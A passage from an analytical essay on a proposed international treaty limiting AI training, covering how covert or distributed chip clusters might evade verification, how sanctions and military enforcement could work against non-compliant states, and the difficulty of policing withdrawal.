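Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. A thousand H100s would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices and use 0.7 megawatts before cooling, a load that is easy to hide in a factory. They could reach the treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days, but matching even Llama 3.1 would take almost two and a half years with 2024 methods. So a site this small could break the treaty long before it became dangerous, if algorithms did not improve much.

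A larger secret project is the greater worry. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025, despite American export controls. In nine days, 100,000 of these chips could match the computation used to train Llama 3.1. A government could make them much easier to hide by dividing them among military bases, where foreign inspectors are least welcome. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) considers some AI agreements verifiable but expects detailed rules for AI in weapons and other sensitive devices to face severe political barriers.

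The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert Chinese project would succeed under Plan A below 10%, and concludes that China would not find it worth trying. One of its readers replied that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China might sign the agreement and cheat even if the secret project failed. The reader has a point, because a failed project might do China little harm if nobody found it. But China would also have to slow its legal AI work, and discovery could restart a race in which America has more chips. It seems wise to expect some cheating and design the agreement to survive small violations.

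A developer could also avoid needing a large site by spreading the training across many small ones. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on computers spread over three continents. The training took about 6 × 10²² operations, six times MIRI's reporting limit, and each computer had only eight H100s. The draft covers this case, because chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are. But an inspector who found one of those computers would see a small and apparently legal machine. A hundred groups of 16 chips could in theory reach 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks. Slow connections would make the work take longer, and the ban on research into distributed training is meant to stop developers from finding ways to reduce that delay.

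### Forcing countries that refuse

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists sanctions and asset restrictions for countries that keep building after diplomacy fails, then narrow cyber and military operations against the sites involved. Members would not have to attack anyone, but they would agree not to retaliate against a measured attack by another member. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

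Iran had no nuclear weapons when it was attacked. Nobody could bomb a Chinese or American data center without risking nuclear war, so military threats would work worst against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Against most other countries, cutting off chip supplies would be safer than military threats and probably more effective, since few companies make the chips.

Governments can also attack on bad evidence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programs that turned out not to exist, and it is even harder to tell from outside what a data center is computing. MIRI's draft would require an attacker to explain its action publicly and let the council review it, but the review might come after the attack. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could also veto the council's finding.

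Withdrawal would be just as hard to police. A departing country would have to give a year's notice and then surrender or disable its large chip clusters. A government leaving in order to build superintelligence would have strong reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger alternative that they left out of the draft, in which China and the United States could install switches in each other's registered clusters that would permanently shut down the chips. That could stop a violation without a war, but each government would have to give its main rival the power to turn off much of its AI.
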